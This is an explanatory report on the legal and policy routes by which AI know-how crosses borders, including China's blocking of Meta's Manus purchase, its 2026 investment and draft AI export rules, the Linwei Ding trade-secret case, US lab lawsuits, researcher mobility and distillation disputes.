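On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it. The NDRC gave no reasons in its one-line statement. Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law".

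### Why the planning agency used investment rules

The NDRC acted under China's 2020 rules on security reviews of foreign investment. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* (2026) notes that Beijing had never publicly used this mechanism before. The agency did not explain why it chose this mechanism, but the powers available to it suggest some reasons.

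| Rules | What they apply to | What officials can do | Difficulty in the Manus case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese catalogue | Transfers of listed technology out of China | Refuse a licence; fine or prosecute the exporter | No entry clearly covered AI agents, and the technology had already left |
| Foreign-investment security review | Foreign purchases of sensitive companies in China | Order the buyer to give up shares or assets and restore the earlier position | Manus's parent company was in Singapore |
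| 2026 outbound-investment regulation | Investment abroad by people and companies in China | Review deals and order investors to sell | Not yet in force |

To use the catalogue, MOFCOM would have had to identify a listed technology and show that Manus had exported it. The entry for AI interfaces might have applied to parts of the product made for Chinese speakers, but it fit a general-purpose agent poorly. Even if MOFCOM had won its case, it would have punished the export without undoing the sale. The investment rules let the NDRC act against the purchase itself without naming any technology.

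Jurisdiction was the weak point in Beijing's case, because the investment rules apply to investments within China and Meta had bought a Singapore company. Trivium suggests that Beijing could argue that Manus still had a presence in China, or that its technology should never have left. The first argument would affect companies with remaining Chinese operations, while the second could affect almost any start-up that began in China.

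The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* (2026) says the NDRC traced where Manus had developed its technology and where its engineers had gained their experience. The published order does not include this reasoning, though the account may be right. Jason Jia, a lawyer quoted in Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 28)* (2026), called the order a typical case of extraterritorial jurisdiction and thought it served mainly to deter similar deals.

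### How far Meta and Manus undid the deal

Trivium had doubted whether China could enforce the order, since both companies were based abroad, but Meta complied. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to stop using the product (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Later that month, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) relayed a report that early backers, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

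In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since 29 December, the date of Meta's purchase. It cited regulatory requirements in "specific parts of the world" without naming them. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that by September the company was independent again under its original founders, but does not say who owns it or how much they paid.

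The order reversed the sale and separated the two companies' data, but it could not erase what people had learned. Meta owned Manus for more than five months before the data split became public, long enough for engineers to discuss designs, failed experiments and plans. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they shared. An order to undo a purchase can still stop the seller's team from passing on more, and for a product that changes every few months, preventing further sharing may matter more than what the buyer has already learned.

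### The 2026 outbound-investment rules

China's cabinet, the State Council, approved a new regulation on outbound investment on 17 April, ten days before the Manus order, and it took effect on 1 July. Article 13, translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), deals directly with know-how that people carry as skills. It bars investors from moving controlled technology abroad without permission by posting technical staff there, organising people to work there, giving technical guidance across the border or arranging training.

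Some companies had treated these activities as a legal grey area, according to Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026). The regulation counts individual residents of China as investors, so it can apply to a start-up's founders as well as the company. Mayer Brown thinks it may even reach foreign founders who have to spend time in China to run their business.

Article 13 covers only technologies that China already prohibits or restricts, so its effect on AI depends on what the catalogue lists. In July 2026 the catalogue had no entry for general AI training methods, but MOFCOM's October 2026 draft would add one. Article 13 also applies to people making investments abroad, and an engineer who simply resigns from a Beijing lab and joins one in California is not obviously an investor.

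Article 15 is broader, allowing a security review of any outbound investment, or any later sale of the assets involved, that may affect national security, whether or not the technology is listed. Article 28 lets officials order investors to sell what they have bought. Morrison Foerster's *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026) concludes that even deals entirely between foreign companies may face review. It also predicts that it will become hard to sustain "offshore washing", in which a Chinese start-up moves its legal base abroad before raising money or selling itself.

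Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 1% of the investment, or $20 million on a deal the size of the Manus sale. The prospect of having to give the company back would deter a buyer much more than the fine.

The NDRC added more detailed measures, in force since 1 December 2026. According to China Economic Review's *China tightens rules on outbound capital* (2026), Chinese investors must now report foreign demands to hand over technology or sell their stakes. A company in TikTok's position would therefore have to tell Beijing about such a demand.

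### Travel limits on AI researchers

Chinese law lets ministries stop citizens from leaving the country if their departure might harm national security or national interests, a power that long predates the current concern about AI. The evidence that China uses this power, or less formal pressure, to keep AI researchers from leaving comes from press reports.

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared they might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain them as a bargaining chip. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had handed their passports to the company. In 2026 The Next Web mentioned "expanded travel restrictions" on top researchers at private companies, but cited no source or rule.

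The measures in these reports differ. Advice to avoid one country leaves a researcher free to go elsewhere, an employer that holds passports may be acting on its own, and an exit ban is a legal order. Together with the report about Manus's founders, these reports make it likely that China restricts some AI specialists' travel, but they do not show how many people are affected or whether the same rules apply across the industry.

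Travel limits, unlike export lists, can prevent a move before anyone has disclosed anything. But they also keep researchers from learning at conferences abroad, and a researcher who has never thought of emigrating may start to when their employer asks for their passport.

### Beijing's reasons and the incentive to leave early

Chinese officials present their rules mainly as protection. Their published explanation of the July regulation cited rising geopolitical risks and fiercer international competition. When the NDRC issued its detailed measures in October, it complained that some countries were demanding that Chinese investors hand over technology or data. The complaint has some basis, since the United States tried to force the sale of TikTok, but it is less relevant to Manus, whose owners chose to sell.

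The Manus order is easier to explain as an attempt to keep AI talent and technology in China. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, told Chan and colleagues that China regards such talent and technology as "a core national security asset" and compared the order to American export controls. If Beijing had let the sale stand, other start-ups could have developed a product in China, moved to Singapore and sold themselves to an American company. Trivium criticises a heavy-handed approach but accepts this point, and asks what would have stopped a more important company such as DeepSeek from doing the same.

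Trivium's main warning is that founders will respond by leaving China earlier or never starting a company there. If Beijing claims control over technology because it was developed in China, a founder who wants to be able to sell to a foreign buyer should leave before developing anything. The rules would then keep established companies in the country but drive out the newest ones, which have the least know-how now but may go on to create the most.

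Little evidence so far shows which effect is larger. The Next Web reports that Moonshot and StepFun, two leading Chinese AI start-ups, were considering moving their legal base back to mainland China, partly because an offshore company now offers less protection and partly because a Chinese stock-market listing looks more attractive. Both are established companies with teams, customers and investors in China, and founders who leave before they have a product are much harder to count.

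## China's October 2026 draft controls on AI training technology

When Meta bought Manus, China's technology export list had no entry that clearly covered AI agents, and none for general methods of training AI models. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed entries for both. If they adopt the draft, a Chinese company will need a licence to send abroad the know-how behind its largest models. No entry on the American export control list has ever covered such know-how.

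MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, proposes 40 additions to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Fourteen of the additions would be bans and 26 restrictions.

### A draft list and a duty already in force

The proposed bans and licence requirements have no legal force yet. The public could comment on them until 15 November. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer based on the Chinese documents, found no amended or final version on 28 October. MOFCOM took about a year to finalise the changes it proposed in December 2022 and about six months to finalise the battery technology changes it proposed in January 2025. At a similar pace, the final list would come between April and October 2027.

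One part of the announcement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with MOFCOM online before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The duty applies when:

- the company transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- it licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China;
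- MOFCOM tells the company to register.

The company identifies the recipient and the destination, describes the technology and its purpose, and estimates the value of the export. It has to judge for itself whether the technology is on the list. Exports still under way on 16 October are also covered.

The rule on foreign control fills part of the gap that the Manus sale exposed. A purchase that gives a foreign company control of listed technology in China now requires registration, even if nobody sends a file abroad. The rule would not cover a start-up that had already moved its technology to Singapore.

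MOFCOM's spokesperson said the purpose of registration was to learn what companies want to export and to guard against possible risks. Registration will let MOFCOM see which AI technologies companies are sending abroad, and to whom, before it settles the final list. The Internet Association proposed something similar to BIS in 2019, suggesting that companies could sometimes report an export instead of applying for a licence.

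Registration may work like a licence in practice, although it is not one, according to Token Runner. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a 22 October post by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, which said that the two companies had registered and had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". A company that only had to notify the ministry would not need to obtain any rights. But the wording may be loose, and MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange only that it had completed the registration for some of its models.

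### The AI entries

The 23 AI technologies fall into four groups: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The table shows the main ones.

| Technology | Proposed status | Threshold or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Core technology of the largest models (266504X) | Restricted | Any one of three tests of compute, size or rank |
| Models trained on "important data" | Restricted | Any size |
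| Models trained on "core data" and offered as a service (266501J) | Banned | Any size |
| Advanced agents (266505X) | Restricted | Breaking a task into 20 or more steps, running 60 or more agents at once, using 200 or more tools |
| High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Banned | Made specially or mainly for those uses |
| Design of AI chips, and advanced packaging (266506X) | Restricted | Chips at 14 nanometres or below |
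| Technology for computing clusters (266507X) | Restricted | More than 10,000 AI chips |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted | |
| AI-driven creation and mutation of malicious code | Banned | |

Token Runner gives the codes and most of the numbers. The codes follow the same pattern as the code for recommendation technology, with a J marking a ban. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) sets out the conditions for the banned agents.

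China's Data Security Law of 2021 distinguishes "important data" from the more sensitive "core data", which includes data that bears on national security or the lifelines of the economy. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the ban as applying to the "core technologies" of models trained on such data. On that reading, a developer that added core data to a training run could not export the methods it used in that run either, so most commercial labs would have good reason to keep such data out.

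The entry on agents would cover the kind of know-how Manus had, but its thresholds look easy to evade. A company could sell an agent with 150 tools and let its customers connect the rest.

The entry on clusters comes closer to the know-how specific to very large models, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together. That is even harder with chips that few people have used for training. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reports that in June the Chinese company Meituan released a model with about a trillion parameters that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. The head of Meituan's model team said the team had to work out how to get repeatable results from those chips and use more of their capacity. A foreign lab that wanted to train on Chinese hardware would value these lessons.

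### Three tests for the largest models

Entry 266504X matters most for training know-how. It reportedly covers a large model's weights, checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and architecture, and methods of optimising training and inference (running the finished model). A Chinese lab would therefore need a licence to export its code, architecture and training methods as well as its weights, whereas BIS's abandoned 2025 entry covered only weights.

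A model meets the entry's conditions if any one of the following is true:

1. Its maker used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its capability is at a "globally leading level", which a note in the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

By some accounts, the third test also takes in how heavily people use the model.

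The compute test uses the same number as the American rule, but it would probably catch few Chinese models by itself. Take a model with 2.4 trillion parameters that uses only 50 billion of them for each token, and suppose that its maker trained it on 40 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, training took

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

or about an eighth of the threshold. To reach 10²⁶, the maker would have to train the same model on more than 330 trillion tokens. The model still meets the size test, because that test counts all 2.4 trillion parameters.

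The hypothetical model from the first section, by contrast, meets the compute test but not the size test. It takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and uses all of its 400 billion parameters for every token, but the size test requires five times as many parameters.

Mixture-of-experts models use a small share of their parameters at a time. They suit developers who are short of chips, because a model can store a great deal without needing much arithmetic for each token. People's Daily credits DeepSeek with improving this design in ways that greatly reduced the computing power needed. MOFCOM did not explain why it added a size test, but a rule based on compute alone would not have covered many of the models that Chinese companies are proudest of.

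### What the draft leaves out or eases

MOFCOM's spokesperson said the key question is whether restricted technology leaves China. A foreign customer who uses a restricted model through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets the customer's software send requests to the model) receives only answers, so this use does not count as an export of the model's technology. Putting a lightweight version on a customer's device does not count as an export either. By contrast, in the June 2026 order on two Claude models, the Commerce Department treated use over the internet as an export.

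Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also distinguishes overseas deployment from API access. A company that puts the model on its own overseas cloud may qualify for an automatic licence, because MOFCOM considers the risk fairly easy to control.

Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers is outside the draft altogether. New open-source releases are not, but they too would get automatic licences. The spokesperson described these as letting a company export more or less as soon as it files the paperwork. The same treatment would apply to:

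- joint research that uses overseas resources;
- computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad;
- sending chip designs to foreign factories for manufacture;
- work on international technical standards.

MOFCOM also promised extra help with exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted.

The spokesperson applied the exemption for API access to *restricted* models. The ban on models trained on core data concerns models that their makers offer as a service, so the exemption may not cover selling access to these models abroad.

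### What the maker of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model would have to do

Suppose the model with 2.4 trillion parameters belongs to a company in Beijing. The model ranks outside the top ten, its training data included no core or important data, and the company has not published the weights or the recipe.

| What the company wants to do | Since 16 October 2026 | If the draft takes effect unchanged |
|---|---|---|
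| Give its Singapore subsidiary the recipe | Register first | Get a licence, which may be automatic |
| Publish a paper on the recipe | Probably nothing, unless MOFCOM asks it to register | Unclear |
| Release the weights openly | Register first | Get an automatic licence |
| Sell API access from servers in China | Nothing | Nothing |

Sharing the recipe with the Singapore subsidiary requires registration because it lets an overseas company use the Beijing parent's technology, even though the parent owns that company. Under the final rules, the parent would need a licence, and the ordinary procedure can take 45 working days. That procedure also requires MOFCOM's approval before "substantive negotiation" begins, which is a strange condition for two parts of one company. The parent could avoid most of this if the work in Singapore counted as joint research, but MOFCOM has not made clear whether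 research with a company's own subsidiary qualifies.

A paper describing an unpublished method is the hardest case, because the exemption covers only technology that has already entered the public domain through papers. The spokesperson listed open-source release among the cases for automatic licences but did not mention new papers. The current registration duty probably does not apply, since a journal article does not obviously transfer ownership or license anything. Once the restriction is in force, however, sending the manuscript to a foreign journal could count as a transfer of technology. American law is clearer because the EAR treat a manuscript as published if its author intends it to become public once accepted. A cautious Chinese company would ask MOFCOM first, or release the training code at the same time as the paper and use the automatic licence for the code.

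DeepSeek and MiniMax have both registered before releasing model weights openly, presumably because an open-source licence lets people abroad use the technology. After the release, the weights are public and the controls no longer apply to them.

API access is simple only while the model stays in China. If the company copied the weights to a data centre in Singapore to give customers in Southeast Asia faster service, it would be deploying a restricted model abroad. For now, it would have to register the transfer if it licensed the model to a local company. Later, it would need a licence, probably an automatic one if it ran the data centre itself. Installing the same model on a Singapore bank's own servers would need an ordinary licence.

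A company can therefore publish the weights more easily than it can give them to a single bank. The EAR create a similar oddity, because an American company can usually publish listed technology without a licence but needs one to explain it to a Chinese employee.

### From closed-door talks to a published draft

The draft followed several months of reports that Beijing was considering stricter controls. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, written before the draft, describes closed-door talks that began in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. MOFCOM led the talks, which involved the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Some of the detail came from an unofficial proposal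 by a group of legal scholars.

On 8 July, in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, Hsiao (2026) described Beijing as edging towards restrictions on overseas access and noted that this would mirror recent moves in Washington. Two weeks later, in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, Li (2026) reported that officials were weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs.

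The October draft covers all three of those subjects in some form, but it contains no general limit on foreigners' *use* of Chinese models. MOFCOM's spokesperson said the ministry had consulted the main companies and taken their suggestions into account. The companies had an obvious interest in continuing to sell API access and release models openly, and the draft protects both. It places more restrictions on training recipes, which companies seldom want to export.

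The official justification for the AI entries is mostly about safety. The spokesperson said that attackers could use technologies such as AI-driven malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence systems and government networks, and that national security could suffer if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained them. The spokesperson added that controls would help keep AI under human control. The ministry called the revision routine, denied that it targeted any country, and pointed out that other major economies also have export controls.

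This argument fits malicious code better than it fits the technology of large clusters, which is no more dangerous in Singapore than in Shanghai unless the concern is who gets ahead. The solar entries also suggest an economic motive, although MOFCOM justified them by citing the growing use of solar technology in space and defence. CSET saw the July 2025 battery entries as a sign that China was confident it led the world in batteries. Chinese analysts told Global Times fairly openly that China used to depend on imported technology but now exports it as well, and so needs to keep its core technologies from leaving the country.

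### Whether open release will suffer

Many developers outside China build products on Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap and can run on the developers' own servers. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports concern that the new rules will make it harder for Chinese companies to take their models overseas.

Before the draft came out, observers disagreed about whether Beijing would restrict open models. In a speech in July, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, and some people took this as a promise that open releases would continue. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thought they were reading too much into one line. Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and Webster concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. Gradient Flow did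 not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but advised companies to have a backup supplier and to stop assuming that every future release would be available worldwide, at once and with downloadable weights.

The draft supports the optimistic view that Chinese companies will be able to keep releasing open models. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) stresses that models already released openly are exempt and that future ones can get automatic licences. Early evidence also supports this view. In November, with the registration duty in force, the Beijing company Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily called the largest open model in the world. Tencent and Meituan also released new models that month.

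The government has strong reasons to let this continue. According to People's Daily, Chinese open models have passed 10 billion downloads. In the week of 9–15 November, Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and had led its rankings for 29 weeks in a row. The newspaper presented these figures as a national achievement.

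However, five weeks of releases under a temporary rule are weak evidence. An automatic licence still requires a company to tell MOFCOM what it is about to release, which gives officials a chance to object in private. They could also remove open release from the list of eased cases in a later revision. This seems most likely if a Chinese open model proved very good at something the government fears, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The draft already restricts AI-assisted vulnerability discovery as a separate technology, and it is unclear how officials would treat a general-purpose model that excelled at it.

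Even if Chinese companies keep releasing model weights, they may publish less about how they trained the models. The draft rules do not forbid such disclosure, but the uncertainty about new papers gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against it. Chinese labs have often published fuller technical reports than their American competitors, so foreign researchers would lose more from this than from a short delay in releasing weights.

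### Size and rank as triggers for controlling a method

MOFCOM picked out certain models and controlled the methods behind them. This avoided having to define a dangerous training method, the problem that defeated American attempts to list AI techniques. The spokesperson said that clear technical thresholds would show companies where they stood. This is largely true for finished models, because a company knows how many parameters its own model has.

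A training recipe is not specific to one model size. The maker of the 2.4-trillion-parameter model could use almost the same recipe to train one with 1.9 trillion parameters, still using 50 billion for each token. Training would still take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the smaller model also stayed out of the top ten, it would meet none of the tests, and the company could argue that its recipe was free to export. That export would give a foreign lab most of what it could learn from the larger model. By contrast, the American "required" test controls only the part of a technology that takes a product past the threshold. If MOFCOM adopted a similar rule, it would control very little of the recipe.

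The draft controls would also be difficult to apply because engineers work out a recipe before they train the model, when it has no rank and its final size may be undecided. A company could discuss the recipe with its Singapore office in March and finish training in August. Whether the March discussion was a restricted export might depend on what the company had decided to build when the discussion took place.

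The rank test's one real advantage over fixed numbers is that it keeps up as training methods improve. A top-ten test would still cover a small model that performed unusually well, including one trained by distillation. The American rule needed complicated arithmetic to deal with that case.

But a model's rank depends on what other companies do. A model in ninth place could fall to eleventh because two competitors released new versions, and its unchanged recipe would become exportable. New models come out so often that a company might only have to wait a few months. There are also many public evaluations, and the same model can rank fifth in programming and thirtieth in mathematics. Foreign organisations run several of the best-known evaluations, so their choice of questions could affect what a Chinese company may export. A company could also keep a strong model off the rankings by not submitting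 it for testing. That would be easy for a model it used only internally, which might also be the one with the most valuable recipe.

The size test, by contrast, could cover too much over time. A model with 2 trillion parameters would still be covered in 2030, when its methods may be common knowledge abroad. MOFCOM has promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, but to do so it would have to keep revising the parameter threshold.

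These faults matter less if licences are easy to get. A company whose harmless export is caught by a test may only have to file one form and wait a short time. If the tests miss an important export, MOFCOM can still tell the company to register under the fourth case in the announcement. The thresholds may therefore serve mainly to bring companies to the ministry, where officials can ask about the technology itself. That would make the system more workable than its definitions suggest, but companies would depend on officials' judgement in the cases the thresholds were meant to settle.

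## Theft, hiring and copying: how AI know-how leaves despite the rules

Licensing systems like those of the United States and China depend on companies asking for permission. But nobody applies for a licence when an employee copies files or changes jobs, or when a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a lab's model. American companies and prosecutors deal with these cases mainly through trade-secret law and contracts.

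### The Google engineer who copied supercomputer files

The best-documented case of theft is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019 to work on the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. A few weeks later Rongshu, a start-up in Beijing, offered to make him chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, to develop software for running large clusters of AI chips.

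Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says the secrets among them covered the design of Google's own AI chips and networking cards, the layout of its other chip systems, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This is close to the cluster technology that China's October 2026 draft would restrict. The charges did not concern data mixtures or training settings.

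Google missed the main thefts for a year and a half. The Wire China, which covered the trial, reports that security staff first questioned Ding in December 2023, after he uploaded 66 more files. He signed a statement saying he had deleted all company material, and the staff closed the case. Later that month someone outside Google told the company that Ding had pitched a start-up to investors in Beijing. Google then checked its logs, found the earlier uploads and went to the FBI. Agents searched Ding's house on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight to Beijing.

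Google's monitoring software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, but Ding had first pasted the material into his own notes, which removed the labels the software relied on. He was caught largely because he advertised his Google experience on stage, so a thief who kept quiet might have gone undetected.

A grand jury first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August and left the theft convictions in place.

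The espionage charges failed because the evidence of Ding's intent dated from after the thefts. Prosecutors had evidence that he courted Chinese state-linked customers in late 2023, but they had told the jury that he stole the files between May 2022 and April 2023. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's conclusion that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

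Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding was sentenced to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

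Probably no Chinese company gained much from the files Ding copied. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone or even opened them after uploading them. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The case is good evidence that one insider could copy a great deal of know-how, but it is not good evidence that the know-how was useful without the people and systems around it.

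In October 2026 the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, the Beijing start-up programme that had invested in it. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that the sanctions were imposed under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which lets the government punish foreign companies that benefit from serious trade-secret theft. The government first used this law in February 2026, according to Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, which adds that lawsuits and prosecutions are often inadequate when the beneficiaries are abroad. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

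### Why prosecutors used theft law instead of export law

The Commerce Department helped investigate Ding, and the Justice Department's export-control section helped prosecute him, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Yet prosecutors did not charge him with an export violation. The Justice Department's announcements do not explain why, but the facts of the case suggest several reasons.

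A theft charge covered the copying itself. Prosecutors had to prove that the information was secret and valuable, that Google had taken reasonable steps to protect it, and that Ding knew his actions would harm Google and benefit someone else. They did not have to prove that any of it left the United States. An export charge would have required an export or an attempted export, and it is not obvious that uploading files to a personal Google account in California counts as either.

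Prosecutors would also have had to classify the files. Some of the chip designs may have matched entries on the Commerce Control List, but much of the cluster software may have been EAR99. BIS introduced its main controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022, five months after Ding began copying. A criminal export charge also requires proof that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

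The deemed-export rule would have helped even less. Google gave Ding access because he needed it for his job, and The Wire China reports that he was close to getting a green card about a year after he joined. If he had the card by May 2022, when the thefts began, he was no longer a foreign person under the EAR.

Theft law also has a gap, because it protects the owner of a secret rather than the country. If a lab willingly sold its training recipe to a Beijing company, there would be no theft to prosecute. Only export law could apply, and it does not currently require a licence for most such recipes.

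### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

A company can sue a competitor it suspects of taking its secrets, but it has to know a good deal about what happened inside the other company. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former researcher, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok model to bring to OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI as well.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that xAI cited eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026), she found that xAI had alleged no misconduct by OpenAI itself. xAI tried again, also alleging that OpenAI had asked Li about his past projects. In June, Lin dismissed the case for good, reasoning that employers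 would otherwise risk a lawsuit whenever they asked candidates about earlier work. OpenAI said that Li had never worked there and that it neither had nor wanted xAI's secrets (Konduparty, 2026).

The case ended before either side had to prove what Li knew or told anyone. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*, explained that xAI had to show that OpenAI had received and used the secrets. This is hard for an outsider because the best evidence would be in OpenAI's code and internal messages, which a plaintiff can usually see only after a judge has allowed its case to proceed.

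More companies are filing trade secret suits, which Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attributes to fierce competition for engineers and the weakness of other legal protection for AI. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 and OpenAI countersued in November, each accusing the other of stealing trade secrets. OpenAI says 400 Apple employees have moved to it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). That dispute is about consumer devices rather than training methods.

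### What an engineer can take to a new job

Most know-how probably moves without anyone stealing a file. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to describe Google's internal document library to the start-up's engineers and to tell them whether any confidentiality requirements applied. The Wire China reports that Ding said they applied to the documents, but not to a person's knowledge once that person had left the job.

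American courts can protect a trade secret whether an employee has memorised it or taken it on paper, but they do not let a company own its former employees' general skill. In AI training, secrets and general skill are hard to separate. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a coefficient called β sets the penalty for drifting too far from the original model. An engineer's first guess at β in a new job might come from published papers, years of practice or a former employer's secret experiments, and the new lab's records would look the same in each case. An engineer can also save a new employer months of work by remembering what failed, and this leaves even less trace.

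Export law adds little when an engineer explains a training recipe to a new employer in Beijing. The recipe is normally EAR99, meaning it is not on the Commerce Control List. Even if BIS listed it, investigators would have to prove what the engineer said in a meeting room in China.

California, where most of the leading American labs are based, has long treated non-compete agreements as void, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 this has applied even to agreements signed in another state. A lab there therefore cannot make its researchers promise to wait a year before joining a competitor. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff on full pay for up to a year while they do no work for anyone else. By the end of that time, some of what they know is out of date.

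Secrecy agreements are valid in California, so a lab can forbid former employees from disclosing its recipes. But in 2020 a California appeals court refused to enforce one so broad that it effectively barred a trader from working in his field. The state's courts also reject the "inevitable disclosure" theory, which lets judges in some other states block a new job because the employee could hardly avoid using the old employer's secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act forbids judges from stopping someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows. These rules helped to build Silicon Valley by letting good engineers and ideas move quickly between companies, and they apply in the same way whether the new employer is in Palo Alto or Shanghai.

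Some senior researchers have openly left for jobs in China, which is legal. Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance in 2025, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent. However, most of the top Chinese researchers in the Carnegie study described earlier stayed at American institutions.

In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who had worked on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution, often for only a year. DeepSeek clearly did not depend on a large group of people returning from American labs. The study does not rule out important contributions from a few returnees, because one person can bring back a training recipe.

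Engineers' skills may also be less useful at a new employer. When Ding was looking for work in China, a recruiter told him that one company was worried about hiring from Google. The company thought Google's systems were so specialised and complete that its engineers might struggle elsewhere. Know-how can also leave China when people move, and China's limits on researchers' travel address this by keeping them at home.

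### Copying a model's abilities from its answers

A developer can distil a model using its answers to a large number of questions, without help from an insider. Many developers lawfully distil their own models or open ones. The dispute is about closed-weight models, whose owners usually forbid customers from using the answers to build a competing product.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through a combined total of more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to the House committee on China. The White House later accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with American labs, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

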